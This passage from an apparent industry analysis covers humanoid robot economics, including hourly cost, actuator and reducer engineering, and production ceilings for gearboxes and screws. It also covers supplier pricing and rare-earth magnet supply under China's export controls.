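Designs also change quickly enough to leave companies with parts they cannot use. Unitree had written down its inventory by 25 million yuan, or 6% of its original cost, mostly because of ageing parts and robots.

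Some customers may also never pay, which makes a high average selling price worth less to the maker. At the end of 2025, UBTECH had made provision for losses on 29% of the money its customers owed it, compared with 5% at Unitree, which usually asks for full or partial payment in advance.

### The cost of an hour's work

A buyer who wants work done can compare robots by their cost per hour. If a robot costs *P*, lasts *L* years, needs *m* a year for repairs and electricity, and works *h* hours a year, each hour costs

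(P / L + m) / h

The table compares a robot at UBTECH's average price of $109,000 with one at $20,000, assuming that upkeep costs 10% of the price each year. It uses the five-year life that Du and Isayama assume in their forecasts, and also a two-year life, because no maker has yet run large numbers of humanoids for five years.

| Hours worked a year | $109,000 robot, 2 years | $109,000 robot, 5 years | $20,000 robot, 2 years | $20,000 robot, 5 years |
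|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $65 | $33 | $12 | $6 |
| 3,000 | $22 | $11 | $4 | $2 |
| 6,000 | $11 | $5 | $2 | $1 |

The expensive robot costs $5 an hour if it works more than 16 hours a day for five years, while the cheap one costs $12 an hour if it works about three hours a day and wears out after two years. A factory could be better off paying five times as much for a robot, provided it lasts. Bank of America's analysts think current humanoids are too fragile and need too much maintenance for round-the-clock industrial work, and also cite short battery life and expensive repairs as obstacles. For now, the top row of the table is probably more realistic than the bottom one.

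These figures are for an hour of robot time, and optimistic forecasts assume that a robot gets more done in that hour than a person would. Du and Isayama calculate payback periods for a robot with twice the output of a human worker, and Bank of America's long-term forecast has each industrial humanoid replacing 2.5 people. The same work costs five times as much if a robot has half a person's output instead of 2.5 times, and five is also roughly the ratio between the prices of the two robots in the table. The assumption may be reasonable for a robot that works three shifts at human speed, but then the extra hours should not also be used to lower the cost per hour. The same inputs determine how soon a robot pays for itself, which is one guide to how fast robots could help produce more robots.

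Most current buyers, such as universities that buy a G1 for experiments, have no need to compare the robot's cost with an hourly wage. According to Counterpoint, manufacturing accounted for only about 13% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, and warehousing for about 5%.

That may be starting to change. Around the start of November 2026, AgiBot proposed a measure called Worken, which combines the number of active robots, the hours they work autonomously and how productive they are. If makers published such figures along with repair costs and retirement dates, buyers could replace the assumed lifetimes and hours in the table with real ones.

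## Motors, gears and screws in the joints

Precision gearboxes sit inside a humanoid robot's actuators, the units that move its joints. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world's factories make enough of these gearboxes for about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly nine times the number makers are on course to ship in 2026. In their analysis, no other part limits production to a lower number. Public data on these parts is thin, and company filings from 2026 suggest that one of the estimate's main inputs is several times too high.

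### A rotary actuator

A rotary actuator turns a joint such as a shoulder or a wrist. Its drive electronics convert battery current into alternating currents and adjust them thousands of times a second. The currents run through a ring of copper coils, the stator, and create a rotating magnetic field. This field turns a second ring, the rotor, which carries permanent magnets. Humanoids often have "frameless" motors, which consist of only these two rings, as Bank of America Institute explains. Designers fit them directly into the joint, which saves the weight of a separate housing, shaft and bearings.

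The motor spins fast but with little torque, so a reducer slows the rotation and multiplies the torque. One encoder measures the rotor's angle so that the drive can time the motor's currents, and another measures the joint's angle after the reducer. Some actuators also have a torque sensor, a piece of metal that twists slightly under load, with gauges that measure the twist. The controller uses these readings to correct the movement and to stop the arm if it hits something.

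The torque at the joint is

joint torque = motor torque × gear ratio × efficiency

Suppose a motor delivers 2 newton metres (N·m) at 3,000 revolutions per minute, and a 50:1 reducer passes on 75% of the energy. The joint gets 2 × 50 × 0.75 = 75 N·m and turns at 60 revolutions per minute. That is just enough for a straight arm to hold a 10 kg box 60 cm from the shoulder. Holding the box takes 59 N·m, and holding the arm takes another 12 N·m if it weighs 4 kg and its centre of mass is halfway along. At full speed and torque, the motor supplies 628 watts and the reducer turns 157 watts into heat. A sealed joint sheds heat slowly, so it can sustain much less torque than it can deliver for a few seconds.

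A high gear ratio also makes a joint stiff. Anything that pushes the arm from outside must spin the rotor through the gears, which multiply the effect of the rotor's inertia by the square of the ratio, or 2,500 at 50:1 but only 64 at 8:1. Stiffness helps an arm place parts accurately, but a leg hits the ground at every step, and a stiff joint sends the shock into the gear teeth. humanoid.guide's *The Humanoid Actuation Report* (2026) gives the usual compromise as ratios of 50:1 to 160:1 in arms and 5:1 to 10:1 in legs. The lower ratio means the leg needs a stronger motor. To produce 75 N·m at the joint at 8:1 and 95% efficiency, the motor must deliver 9.9 N·m, five times as much as the motor in the arm.

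### A linear actuator

A linear actuator pushes and pulls a rod, as a piston does, and can bend a knee or an ankle. It has the same kinds of electronics, motor and encoder as a rotary actuator, but a screw takes the place of the reducer and a force sensor that of the torque sensor. The force on the rod is

force = 2π × efficiency × motor torque / lead

where the lead is the distance the screw advances in one turn. With the same 2 N·m motor, a lead of 5 mm and an efficiency of 80%, the rod pushes with about 2,000 newtons, the weight of 200 kg. If it attaches 5 cm from the axis of the knee, it produces about 100 N·m there. At 3,000 revolutions per minute the rod moves 25 cm a second.

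The simplest type, a lead screw, slides inside its nut and loses much of the motor's energy to friction. A ball screw replaces this sliding with steel balls that roll between the shaft and the nut. A planetary roller screw has threaded rollers that circle the shaft and touch the threads at many more points than balls can, so it carries heavier loads and lasts longer than a ball screw. Bank of America's analysts say it is also more efficient, but humanoid.guide found that Western and Chinese sources give significantly different efficiency figures.

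### Three types of reducer

In a planetary reducer, a central gear drives several others around it, and these roll inside a toothed ring. With 18 teeth on the central gear and 90 on the ring, the ratio is 1 + 90/18, or 6:1. The gears are thick and rigid, so they survive shocks, and factories can cut them much as they cut other gears.

A cycloidal reducer has a lobed disc that wobbles inside a ring of pins. A disc with 39 lobes in a ring of 40 pins rotates by one lobe for each turn of the motor, a ratio of 39:1. Many lobes share the load. The maker has to match the disc to the pins very closely, since a loose fit leaves play and a tight one jams. Large industrial arms use the RV reducer, a version with an extra planetary stage, in their bases and shoulders.

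In a strain-wave reducer, also known as a harmonic reducer, an oval plug turns inside a thin steel cup, bending it so that the fine teeth on its outer surface press into a rigid ring. If the cup has 200 teeth and the ring 202, the cup turns backward by two teeth with each turn of the plug, so one light, flat unit provides a 100:1 reduction.

The figures in the table come from the draft prospectus (2026) of Laifual, a Chinese maker of strain-wave gears. Laifual commissioned the consultancy CIC to do a market study for the prospectus.

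| Reducer | Play between the gears | Torque | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strain-wave | Under 0.5 arcminutes | 0.5–1,000 N·m | 30–160 |
| RV | Under 1 arcminute | 100–28,000 N·m | 30–250 |
| Planetary | 5–10 arcminutes | 10–10,000 N·m | 3–512 |

An arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree. If a hand is 60 cm from the shoulder, 10 arcminutes of play in the shoulder joint lets the hand move by 1.7 mm, while half an arcminute lets it move by less than 0.1 mm. That difference is the main reason to pay for strain-wave reducers in arms.

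Sources disagree about which type of reducer each joint uses. Denain and Rivière place planetary reducers in the thighs, cycloidal ones in the elbows and strain-wave ones in wrists and fingers. Laifual's prospectus puts strain-wave reducers in elbows, hips and shoulders as well. According to humanoid.guide, cycloidal reducers are nearly absent from humanoids because they weigh too much.

Strain-wave reducers are hard to make because the cup has to be thin enough to bend and strong enough to bend billions of times. It flexes twice for each turn of the motor. At 3,000 revolutions per minute, the 10,000-hour life that Laifual claims for its products means 3.6 billion flexes, and a small flaw in the steel can grow into a crack long before that. McKinsey adds that factories need dedicated tools and measuring equipment, and that customers take a long time to approve a new supplier. Denain and Rivière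 are less worried, because the tolerances are in micrometres rather than the nanometres of chipmaking and the work needs no clean room. CIC found that leading suppliers had cut some key steps from hours to minutes and could deliver within three to four weeks.

### Grinding the threads of a roller screw

The supply of roller screws depends on a single manufacturing operation, thread grinding, according to humanoid.guide. Leaderdrive, a Suzhou maker of strain-wave reducers that wants to expand into screws, described the operation in a July 2026 filing to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (绿的谐波, 2026). The threads must be accurate to within micrometres. If one is slightly off, some rollers carry more than their share of the load and wear out early.

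Makers grind the threads after hardening the steel. The long, narrow nut in a type of roller screw common in humanoids is the most difficult to grind, because the grinding wheel, mounted on a slender rod, has to reach deep inside it. The rod vibrates, which can leave ripples in the surface.

Only a few German and Japanese companies make screw-grinding machines of the required quality in volume, according to Leaderdrive, and they take 12 to 24 months to deliver one. Leaderdrive puts the price on the order of 10 million yuan, though its own comparison lists a German model at €600,000 to €1 million, or roughly 5 to 8 million yuan.

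Cheaper Chinese machines could ease this limit. Leaderdrive pays 1.5 to 2 million yuan each for thread grinders from Jiangsu Juanji. It says they can produce screws with a yield of 80% and grind long nuts two to four times as fast as imported machines. These claims need independent confirmation. The same two people control both companies, and the exchange had asked Leaderdrive to justify its dealings with Jiangsu Juanji.

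### Epoch AI's ceilings

Denain and Rivière divide the world's yearly output of each part by the number used in one humanoid. The result is how many humanoids per year existing factories could supply with that part if nobody else bought it.

| Reducer | World output a year | Number per humanoid | Ceiling, humanoids a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal and RV | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
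| Strain-wave | 12 million | 12 | 1,000,000 |

The figure of 12 strain-wave reducers per robot follows from the other two figures in that row. The robot has 22 reducers in total, near the low end of the 20 to 40 that Denain and Rivière consider typical.

By the same method, torque sensors and high-resolution encoders would each be enough for 1.25 million humanoids a year, planetary roller screws for 1.5 million, and ball screws and lead screws for 2.5 million each. Motion controllers would be enough for 3.75 million and servo motors for about 4.5 million. Cameras, bearings, batteries and wiring are far from limiting production. Factories make 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them.

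### How far to trust the ceilings

The figure of 12 million strain-wave reducers is hard to reconcile with the suppliers' accounts. By CIC's count, robot makers in China bought 1.4 million in 2025 for 1.3 billion yuan, or about 930 yuan each. Robot makers worldwide spent 3.3 billion yuan. The Japanese company Harmonic Drive Systems charged roughly 1,900 yuan per reducer in China. If robot makers outside China paid between 930 and 1,900 yuan each, the worldwide total was 2.4 to 3.6 million reducers.

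Strain-wave reducers are also used in machine tools, medical devices and spacecraft, but Leaderdrive earns about 75% of its revenue from robots. If that share holds for the whole industry, total output was between 3 and 5 million reducers. At 12 per robot, that would equip at most 270,000 to 390,000 humanoids instead of a million, fewer than the limits for planetary and cycloidal reducers. This estimate is rough because it combines sales with average prices, but world output could reach the 12 million reducers needed for a million humanoids only if other industries bought more than twice as many as robot makers did.

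All the ceilings also assume that humanoid makers get the whole supply. In 2025, industrial robots took about 1 million of the 1.4 million strain-wave reducers sold to Chinese robot makers, and humanoids took 11%, or about 150,000. To give humanoids the rest, suppliers would have to stop selling to makers of industrial arms, including the arms that humanoid factories and their suppliers may need. Dividing the 150,000 reducers by the 15,200 humanoids that CIC counts as shipped in China in 2025 gives an average of about 10 per robot. That is close to Denain and Rivière's 12 but half the "about 20" that Laifual's prospectus gives for a typical design. Many Chinese humanoids are small and probably have planetary reducers in most joints.

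Other assumptions make the ceilings too low. Robot makers that build their own reducers may not appear in supply data. Denain and Rivière's ceilings imply 12 reducers in a quadruped and 22 in a humanoid. At those rates, Unitree's output in 2025 would have needed about 440,000 reducers, slightly more than Leaderdrive sold to all its customers. Unitree designs its own reducers, although 虎嗅网's *宇树自研减速器，绿的谐波开始准备“Plan B”* (2026) points out that a company can describe a part as developed in-house while paying others to machine it.

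The method also assumes fixed capacity, but suppliers are expanding quickly. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, and think a surge in demand could increase it 10- to 30-fold. Money is unlikely to limit this expansion. Leaderdrive budgeted about 1.4 billion yuan for a project that would add a million strain-wave reducers and 200,000 actuators a year. Twelve such projects would cost about 17 billion yuan ($2.4 billion) and supply strain-wave reducers for another million humanoids a year.

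Dexterous hands could lower the ceilings again. Denain and Rivière give roughly 50 actuators for each of Optimus's hands, whereas McKinsey's count of 50 seems to cover both. If each of 50 actuators needed a reducer, the total per robot would rise from 22 to 72. Finger gearboxes are much smaller than those in arms, so they would not take supply directly from other joints, but existing factories may not be able to make enough of them. In the first half of 2026, only 10.6% of the strain-wave reducers that Laifual shipped, about 25,000 units, had a diameter of 52 mm or less. Even if all of these were small enough for a finger, they would supply only 500 robots at 50 each. According to humanoid.guide, only a handful of qualified suppliers make the tiny motors that drive fingers.

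### Where McKinsey disagrees

McKinsey sorts humanoid parts by the risk that supply will fall behind demand as production grows towards 2035. It assesses the number of qualified suppliers and how quickly they could expand, whereas Denain and Rivière count units.

| Part | Ceiling by Denain and Rivière's method | McKinsey's risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | Not among the high-risk parts |
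| Cycloidal and RV reducers | 500,000 | Easier to scale up than strain-wave |
| Strain-wave reducers | 1 million | High |
| High-resolution encoders | 1.25 million | Medium |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million | High for six-axis sensors |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | High, and more acute than strain-wave |
| Servo motors | about 4.5 million | Low |

The two rankings agree that motors, cameras, bearings and batteries are not the bottleneck, and differ most over screws and gearboxes. Denain and Rivière's ceiling for roller screws is three times as high as their ceiling for planetary or cycloidal gearboxes, while McKinsey considers roller screws the tighter bottleneck. Leaderdrive's filing supports McKinsey. Gearbox makers can double their shipments within a year, but a screw maker may wait two years for a single grinding machine. A million robots like the one in Bank of America's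 estimate, each with 14 linear actuators, would also need 14 million screws. At a yield of 80%, factories would have to start work on 17.5 million.

McKinsey is also more convincing on reducers. Its high rating for strain-wave drives fits the lower output that supplier accounts suggest. The ceiling for cycloidal reducers matters little if humanoids hardly use them. Planetary reducers are harder to judge because the estimate of 3 million a year may leave out many that robot makers build for themselves.

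Six-axis force sensors, which measure pushes and twists in every direction, are a different kind of bottleneck. Their makers must calibrate each one by applying known loads, and McKinsey reports that little of this work is automated. It also reports that carmakers and phone makers buy too few of these sensors to have created a large supply. McKinsey gives high bottleneck ratings to touch sensors, which have no standard design, and to compact linear guides, the rails that keep a sliding part straight. Its list also includes magnets, though Bank of America's analysts did not expect them to run short in the near term.

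### Suppliers and prices

Prices for strain-wave reducers differ by a factor of three between makers. Laifual's prospectus does not name its rivals, but their founding dates and stock listings identify the two in the table. The figures cover sales to robot makers in China in 2025.

| Supplier | Units | Revenue (million yuan) | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderdrive | 374,000 | 360 | 960 yuan ($140) |
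| Laifual | 291,000 | 167 | 570 yuan ($83) |
| Harmonic Drive Systems | 60,000 | 115 | 1,900 yuan ($280) |

虎嗅网 reports that Laifual shipped 239,500 reducers in the first half of 2026, 112% more than a year earlier, while its average cost per unit fell from 482 to 351 yuan. Its gross margin on reducers and metal parts rose from 20.7% to 29.6%. If the margin on reducers alone was the same, their average price fell from about 610 to 500 yuan, and Laifual passed most of the saving on to customers. The company ran at 95.1% of its half-year capacity of 270,000 reducers, and at the end of July it had orders for more than 400,000, about nine months of work.

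Leaderdrive sold 425,000 strain-wave reducers in 2025, 72.5% more than in 2024, according to 中财网's *人形机器人量产加速 绿的谐波龙头优势全面爆发* (2026). Its factories had capacity for 640,000 that year and ran at 68% of it, according to 中财网's *人形机器人需求爆发 绿的谐波产能扩张抢占万亿空间* (2026). Its revenue suggests that it sold about 260,000 in the first half of 2026, which would be around 80% of six months' output at the 2025 capacity. One long-standing customer, which began mass-producing humanoids in 2025, bought 40 million yuan of joint reducers that year, or about 42,000 at Leaderdrive's average price.

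Even so, Leaderdrive has postponed its million-unit expansion from the end of 2026 to the end of 2028. 虎嗅网 links the delay to the variety of humanoid designs, which makes switching quickly between models more valuable than adding machines for one model. Leaderdrive is investing 100 million yuan in an assembly system that can switch quickly. It also faces the risk that large customers such as Unitree will make more of their own reducers. Its gross margin fell from 41% in 2023 to 32% in the first half of 2026. Prices and margins have both fallen, which would be unlikely in a shortage, so strain-wave reducers probably did not limit humanoid output in 2026. humanoid.guide lists overcapacity among the industry's main risks.

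Leaderdrive's filing also gives average prices for the drive electronics and for complete joint modules, which combine a motor, a reducer and sensors. These averages exclude sales to Jiangsu Juanji.

| Product | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint module | 9,529 yuan | 7,050 yuan | 4,884 yuan |
| Rotary actuator | 6,939 yuan | 2,803 yuan | 5,040 yuan |
| Drive electronics | 2,391 yuan | 2,723 yuan | 1,654 yuan |

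The average price of a joint module almost halved in two years, while sales rose from 110 to 1,801. Part of the drop may come from a shift to smaller models. Swings in the average price of rotary actuators show how much the product mix can distort these figures. A module cost about $710 in 2025, almost three times the $255 per rotary actuator that Bank of America's cost estimate implies for 2030.

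Roller screws are at an earlier stage. Leaderdrive has formed a joint venture with SKF of Sweden, one of the few established makers. The July article in 中财网 says that Leaderdrive already mass-produces roller screws, but the company's filing that month describes them as a product it intends to develop, and the August article says it was still buying equipment and testing the technology.

Lambert reports that some suppliers' parts for Tesla's Optimus have failed inspection. The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins* adds that the automated equipment on Tesla's lines has also caused trouble. These problems arose at a rate of several hundred robots a week, which would use only a few per cent of the world's supply of reducers, even by the lower estimate. At that stage, inconsistent quality limited Tesla more than the global supply of parts did.

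### Designs that avoid the scarce parts

Designers can replace most of the scarce parts with some loss of performance. Bank of America's analysts expect some makers to leave out linear actuators, or to save money by fitting ball screws instead of roller screws. They also expect planetary reducers to replace strain-wave ones in some robots' legs. If all three types of reducer were interchangeable, Denain and Rivière's supply figures would add up to 17 million a year, enough for about 770,000 robots instead of 500,000. A robot with wheels instead of legs needs about a dozen fewer large actuators.

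Low gear ratios can also make torque sensors unnecessary, because with little friction between the motor and the joint, the drive can estimate torque from the motor's current. In a stiff arm joint, friction hides small forces, but the two encoders can measure them from the twist of the reducer. If a reducer has a stiffness of 20,000 N·m per radian, a load of 20 N·m twists it by 0.001 radians, or 0.06 degrees. An encoder with 131,072 steps per turn can detect 0.003 degrees, which corresponds to about 1 N·m. At least one supplier already markets this method as a replacement for torque sensors, according to humanoid.guide. However, it needs two good encoders per joint, and those have as low a ceiling as torque sensors in Denain and Rivière's analysis.

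Several leading makers have moved the hand's motors into the forearm, where there is more space, and pull the fingers with cables. The cables can stretch and are hard to route through a moving wrist. Many jobs in warehouses and light manufacturing don't need fingers, and Denain and Rivière note that Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, has performed high-precision tasks with simple grippers. Tesla is keeping its complex hand but separating the touch sensors, which wear out. *Tesla Reportedly Can't Get the Hands to Work on Its Optimus Robot* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a removable "sensing glove" that would hold the sensors, so that a technician could replace them without taking the hand apart.

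## Rare-earth magnets

A large humanoid robot contains an estimated 3 to 4 kg of neodymium-iron-boron (NdFeB) magnets, about as much as the drive motor of an electric car. All the humanoids on course to ship in 2026 need only about 0.1% of the world's yearly output. But China makes 94% of the strongest type, and since April 2025 it has required a licence to export many of them. Robot makers elsewhere can therefore run short even when world output is ample.

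### Why joint motors use NdFeB

A motor produces torque because a magnetic field pushes on the current in its coils. The force on a wire at right angles to the field is

force = field × current × length of wire in the field

An NdFeB magnet's field is about three times as strong as that of a ferrite magnet, the cheap ceramic kind found on refrigerator doors. With ferrite, the same coils would need three times the current to produce the same torque, and would give off nine times as much heat because heat rises with the square of the current. A designer could fit larger motors instead, but the shoulder has to lift the motors in the elbow, wrist and hand, so heavier motors in the arm require stronger ones further up.

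Some motors have no permanent magnets and create the second field with another current. This works better in large motors than in small ones. A smaller magnet of the same shape has the same field strength at its surface, but a coil half as wide has a quarter of the cross-section for its copper and can carry only about a quarter of the current. Some electric cars have magnet-free motors, but one would be very hard to fit into a robot's finger.

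NdFeB magnets are vulnerable to heat. A magnet consists of microscopic crystal grains magnetised in the same direction, and a strong enough opposing field from the motor's coils can permanently flip some of them. The magnet's resistance to this, called coercivity, falls quickly as the magnet warms. Small additions of dysprosium or terbium, two of the "heavy" rare earths, raise the coercivity enough for NdFeB magnets to work at up to 180°C, according to the International Energy Agency's *Rare Earth Elements*. They also weaken the magnet slightly and are expensive. In 2025 dysprosium oxide cost $239 per kilogram on average and terbium oxide $1,010, according to the US Geological Survey's *Rare Earths (Heavy)* (Johnston, 2026).

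### From ore to magnet

Rare earths come out of the ground mixed together. Hard-rock mines crush and mill the ore and concentrate the rare-earth minerals, and a chemical plant then turns the concentrate into a mixed rare-earth compound. Much of the world's dysprosium and terbium comes from clays in southern China and Myanmar, where miners wash the elements out with a salt solution. This process can contaminate groundwater.

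Separating the rare earths from one another is the hardest chemical step because they behave almost alike. A refinery mixes the dissolved rare earths with a solvent that takes up one element slightly more readily than the next, and repeats this dozens or hundreds of times. Heavy rare earths can need up to 40 times as many stages as light ones. The refinery sells the separated elements as oxides, and another plant converts these to metal, usually by passing a current through molten salt.

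A magnet maker melts the rare-earth metal with iron and boron, casts the alloy into thin flakes and mills them to powder. A press compacts the powder in a magnetic field, which lines up the grains, and a furnace sinters it, fusing it into a solid block. The maker then cuts the block to shape, coats the pieces against rust and magnetises them. Bonded magnets, made of powder in a plastic binder, are cheaper but weaker.

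| Stage | China's share | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Mining, all rare earths | 69% | 2025 |
| Mining, the four magnet elements | 60% | 2024 |
| Refining, the four magnet elements | 91% | 2024 |
| Sintered magnets | 94% | 2024 |
| Bonded magnets | 80% | 2024 |

The four magnet elements are neodymium, praseodymium, dysprosium and terbium. The first row combines China's mine output of 270,000 tonnes, from the Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements and U.S. Supply Chains*, with a world total of 390,000 tonnes from Light Metal Age. The other rows are from the IEA. McKinsey puts China's share at 69% for mining and 90% for "magnet processing and refining". The 69% matches the figure for all rare earths, including cerium and lanthanum, which robot motors do not need. The 90% matches the refining figure but slightly understates China's share of finished magnets.

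China made only about half of all sintered magnets in 2005, when Japan made most of the rest. Japan is still second, with around 5%. China is less dominant in mining heavy rare earths. Myanmar supplied more than 40% of the dysprosium and terbium mined in 2024, but it has sent its ore to Chinese refineries for decades.

### Magnets in one robot

*Humanoid robotics sector accelerates on multiple commercialization fronts in March*, by the rare-earth market consultancy Adamas Intelligence, puts the magnets in an advanced humanoid at about 4 kg. Adamas later estimated that 10,000 professional humanoids with 30 to 40 degrees of freedom need more than 30 tonnes, or over 3 kg each. Argus, which publishes commodity prices, gives 3.5 to 4 kg but cites unnamed industry estimates, so its range may not be independent of Adamas's figures.

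The amount of magnet in a robot depends mostly on the number and size of its motors. A robot with 35 joints and 3 to 4 kg of magnets has an average of 85 to 115 g per joint, with far more in a hip than in a finger. Adamas Intelligence's *What Boston Dynamics Atlas reveals about the future of NdFeB magnet demand* notes that robots could also come with interchangeable tools, each with its own motors, which would raise the total.

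Small robots need much less magnet material than full-size ones. If magnet mass is proportional to joint torque, a robot the size of Unitree's G1, which needs about a third of the torque of a full-size robot, would contain 1 to 1.4 kg. Applying the estimates of 3 to 4 kg to every robot shipped in 2026 therefore overstates magnet demand, because many of those robots were small.

### Tonnage at different volumes

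World output of NdFeB magnets is uncertain, but two calculations give a range. Adamas Intelligence's *Humanoid robots and the future of motors and NdFeB markets* equates 10 billion humanoids with 186 years of current production, which implies about 215,000 tonnes a year at 4 kg of magnets per robot. The IEA forecasts that demand for the four magnet elements will rise by a third from 2024 to just over 120,000 tonnes in 2030, so it was about 90,000 tonnes in 2024. The IEA also equates 57,000 tonnes of magnets with 18,000 tonnes of rare earths. At that ratio, 90,000 tonnes would make about 285,000 tonnes of magnets, but this estimate is too high because some of the material goes into other products.

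The table uses 215,000 tonnes. It also expresses the amount of magnets in the robots as equivalent numbers of cars and wind turbines. The IEA calculates that the 57,000 tonnes of rare-earth magnets China exported in 2025 would be enough for 20 million electric vehicles or 6,400 offshore turbines.

| Humanoids a year | Magnets at 3–4 kg each | Share of world output | Same as this many electric cars | Or this many offshore turbines |
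|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 300–400 tonnes | 0.1–0.2% | 105,000–140,000 | 34–45 |
| 1 million | 3,000–4,000 tonnes | 1.4–1.9% | 1.1–1.4 million | 340–450 |
| 10 million | 30,000–40,000 tonnes | 14–19% | 11–14 million | 3,400–4,500 |

Ten million humanoids a year would need about as much magnet material as the motors of all the electric cars now sold annually. Those motors account for 9% of demand for magnet rare earths, equivalent to about 26,000 tonnes of magnets. At 2 to 4 kg per car, the 17 million electric cars sold in 2024 would contain 34,000 to 68,000 tonnes. The 26,000-tonne figure may be lower because some of the cars are plug-in hybrids with small motors and others have motors without magnets.

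### The April 2025 licences

On 4 April 2025, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and its customs agency imposed export controls on seven rare earths, with immediate effect. MOFCOM's *Announcement No.18 of 2025* (2025) requires a licence to export dysprosium and terbium as metals, oxides or alloys, and to export NdFeB magnets or magnet powder containing either element. It does not cover NdFeB magnets that contain neither. If customs officers question whether a shipment needs a licence, they hold the goods until they have an answer, so even exempt magnets can arrive late.

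Exports of rare-earth magnets fell sharply in April and May. Carmakers in the United States and Europe struggled to find supplies, and some cut production or closed lines for a time. Exports recovered over the following months as the ministry granted licences, but magnets made outside China continued to sell at a large premium.

McKinsey reports that Musk has said publicly that magnet supply constraints affected Optimus production. A delay in 2025 is plausible, since Tesla was trying to start production just as exports collapsed. But the magnet shortage probably explains little of that year's production shortfall, given Tesla's trouble with the hands and other parts. The licensing rules were still in force in August 2026, when Tesla was reportedly building several hundred robots a week. At 4 kg of magnets per robot, building 500 robots a week takes 2 tonnes of magnets, less than 0.2% of what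 China exported in an average week of 2025.

Foreign robot makers may also be able to avoid the licence by importing finished parts. According to *China Suspends Export Controls*, by the law firm Pillsbury, Chinese rules exempt electronic components and products made by further processing the magnets. If complete motors and actuators qualify, robot makers would have an incentive to buy them from Chinese suppliers rather than build their own. A company in California, for example, could import a finished motor without a licence but would need one to import magnets for a motor it winds itself.

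### The October 2025 rules and their suspension

MOFCOM went much further on 9 October 2025, issuing six new notices, four of them jointly with customs. MOFCOM's *商务部 海关总署公告 2025 年第 57 号* (2025) covers holmium, magnets that contain it, and four other elements. According to the IEA, many magnet makers had been switching to holmium from the elements that China restricted in April. MOFCOM's *商务部 海关总署公告 2025 年第 56 号* (2025) covers equipment for processing rare earths, such as the tanks refineries use to separate them. Foreign companies would need this equipment to build their own supply chain.

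The widest of the notices, MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), applied to goods outside China. A foreign company would have needed Chinese permission to export magnets containing dysprosium or terbium, or "parts, components, and modules" with such magnets inside. For foreign-made goods, the rule applied if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. The notice's model declaration for exporters extends that threshold to finished products.

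The 0.1% threshold is low enough to cover some humanoid robots. A humanoid with 4 kg of magnets containing 2% dysprosium by weight would contain 80 g of dysprosium, worth about $22 at the 2025 oxide price. That is more than 0.1% of the value of a $20,000 robot, but less than 0.1% of the value of a $35,000 one. The ministry would in principle have refused applications involving military users, and would have decided case by case on applications for research into AI with potential military uses. The second provision could affect robotics companies that also work with armed forces.

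The rule for foreign-made goods was due to take effect on 1 December 2025, but on 7 November, after a summit between Presidents Xi and Trump, China suspended all six notices until 10 November 2026, according to CIRS Group's *China Temporarily Suspends Export Controls on Key Raw Materials*. The April controls stayed in force. According to Johnston, by December 2025 China had begun to give selected exporters general licences, which presumably spared them a separate application for each shipment.

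Japan's access to rare earths became less secure soon afterwards. *MOFCOM Announces Tiered Listing of 40 Japanese Entities* (Jiang and Xiong, 2026) describes China's January rules on exports of dual-use goods that could strengthen Japan's military, and its February restrictions on named Japanese organisations. Rare earths are on China's dual-use list, so the rules could cover materials needed by Japan's magnet industry, the world's second largest, although China did not specify which products they affect.

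On 9 November 2026, a day before the suspension was due to end, the ministry extended it by two months to 10 January 2027 while China and the United States negotiated a longer trade deal (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026)). The extension covers the same six notices, according to Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026). Exporters of dysprosium and terbium still needed licences on 1 December (Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026)). A robot maker ordering parts in December 2026 for spring delivery cannot know which rules will apply when the parts ship.

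### Magnet plants outside China

In 2025, MP Materials began operating a new magnet plant in the United States, and Neo Performance Materials began operating one in Estonia. The IEA lists what such plants should produce by 2035, but not what they have produced so far. It expects 2,100 tonnes a year from MP's Independence plant, 4,900 from the company's planned 10X plant and 2,800 from Neo's expansion in Narva. These are almost certainly tonnes of magnets, although the agency labels them as tonnes of rare-earth content. The ten magnet and alloy projects it lists total about 36,000 tonnes, twice the rare-earth content it expects from all such plants outside China.

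Plants outside China produce few magnets today. If China makes 94% of the world's magnets, everyone else makes about 13,000 tonnes. The IEA also estimates that existing plants outside China meet 14% of non-Chinese demand, which works out at nearly 18,000 tonnes. Much of this output comes from Japan. It would be enough for several million humanoids, but carmakers and other manufacturers already buy these magnets, and many would pay more to secure them.

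The IEA expects plants outside China to make about 57,000 tonnes of magnets in 2035 if companies complete the projects they have announced. The projects could fall behind schedule because few companies outside China can turn oxides into metal, and few sell the machines that cast the alloy or align the powder. Buyers can wait years for such equipment. According to the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment*, planned magnet production in 2035 is only a third of expected mine output, so some ore from new Western mines may still have to go to China.

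A new magnet plant outside China may still need a Chinese licence. The United States bought all its imported terbium compounds and metals from China between 2021 and 2024, and no American company produced heavy rare earths in sustained commercial quantities in 2025. If a plant in Texas adds Chinese dysprosium to its magnets, it needs a licence for the dysprosium instead of the magnets. Refining is growing outside China, but *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute, 2026) describes the capacity as relatively small.

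### Using fewer rare earths

The simplest way to avoid the April licences is to leave out dysprosium and terbium and keep the motor cool. Ordinary NdFeB magnets without either element work reliably up to about 80°C. Suppose a motor with heavy rare earths can run at 150°C in a room at 25°C, so it can warm up by 125°C, compared with 55°C for the motor without them. Coil heat rises with the square of torque, so the torque that the cooler motor can sustain is

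√(55 / 125) ≈ 66%

of the original. The robot loses a third of its lifting power in long tasks but much less in short bursts. Better cooling or a larger motor could make up the difference. Robots that work near people have to keep their surfaces cool in any case, so some joints may already do without heavy rare earths.

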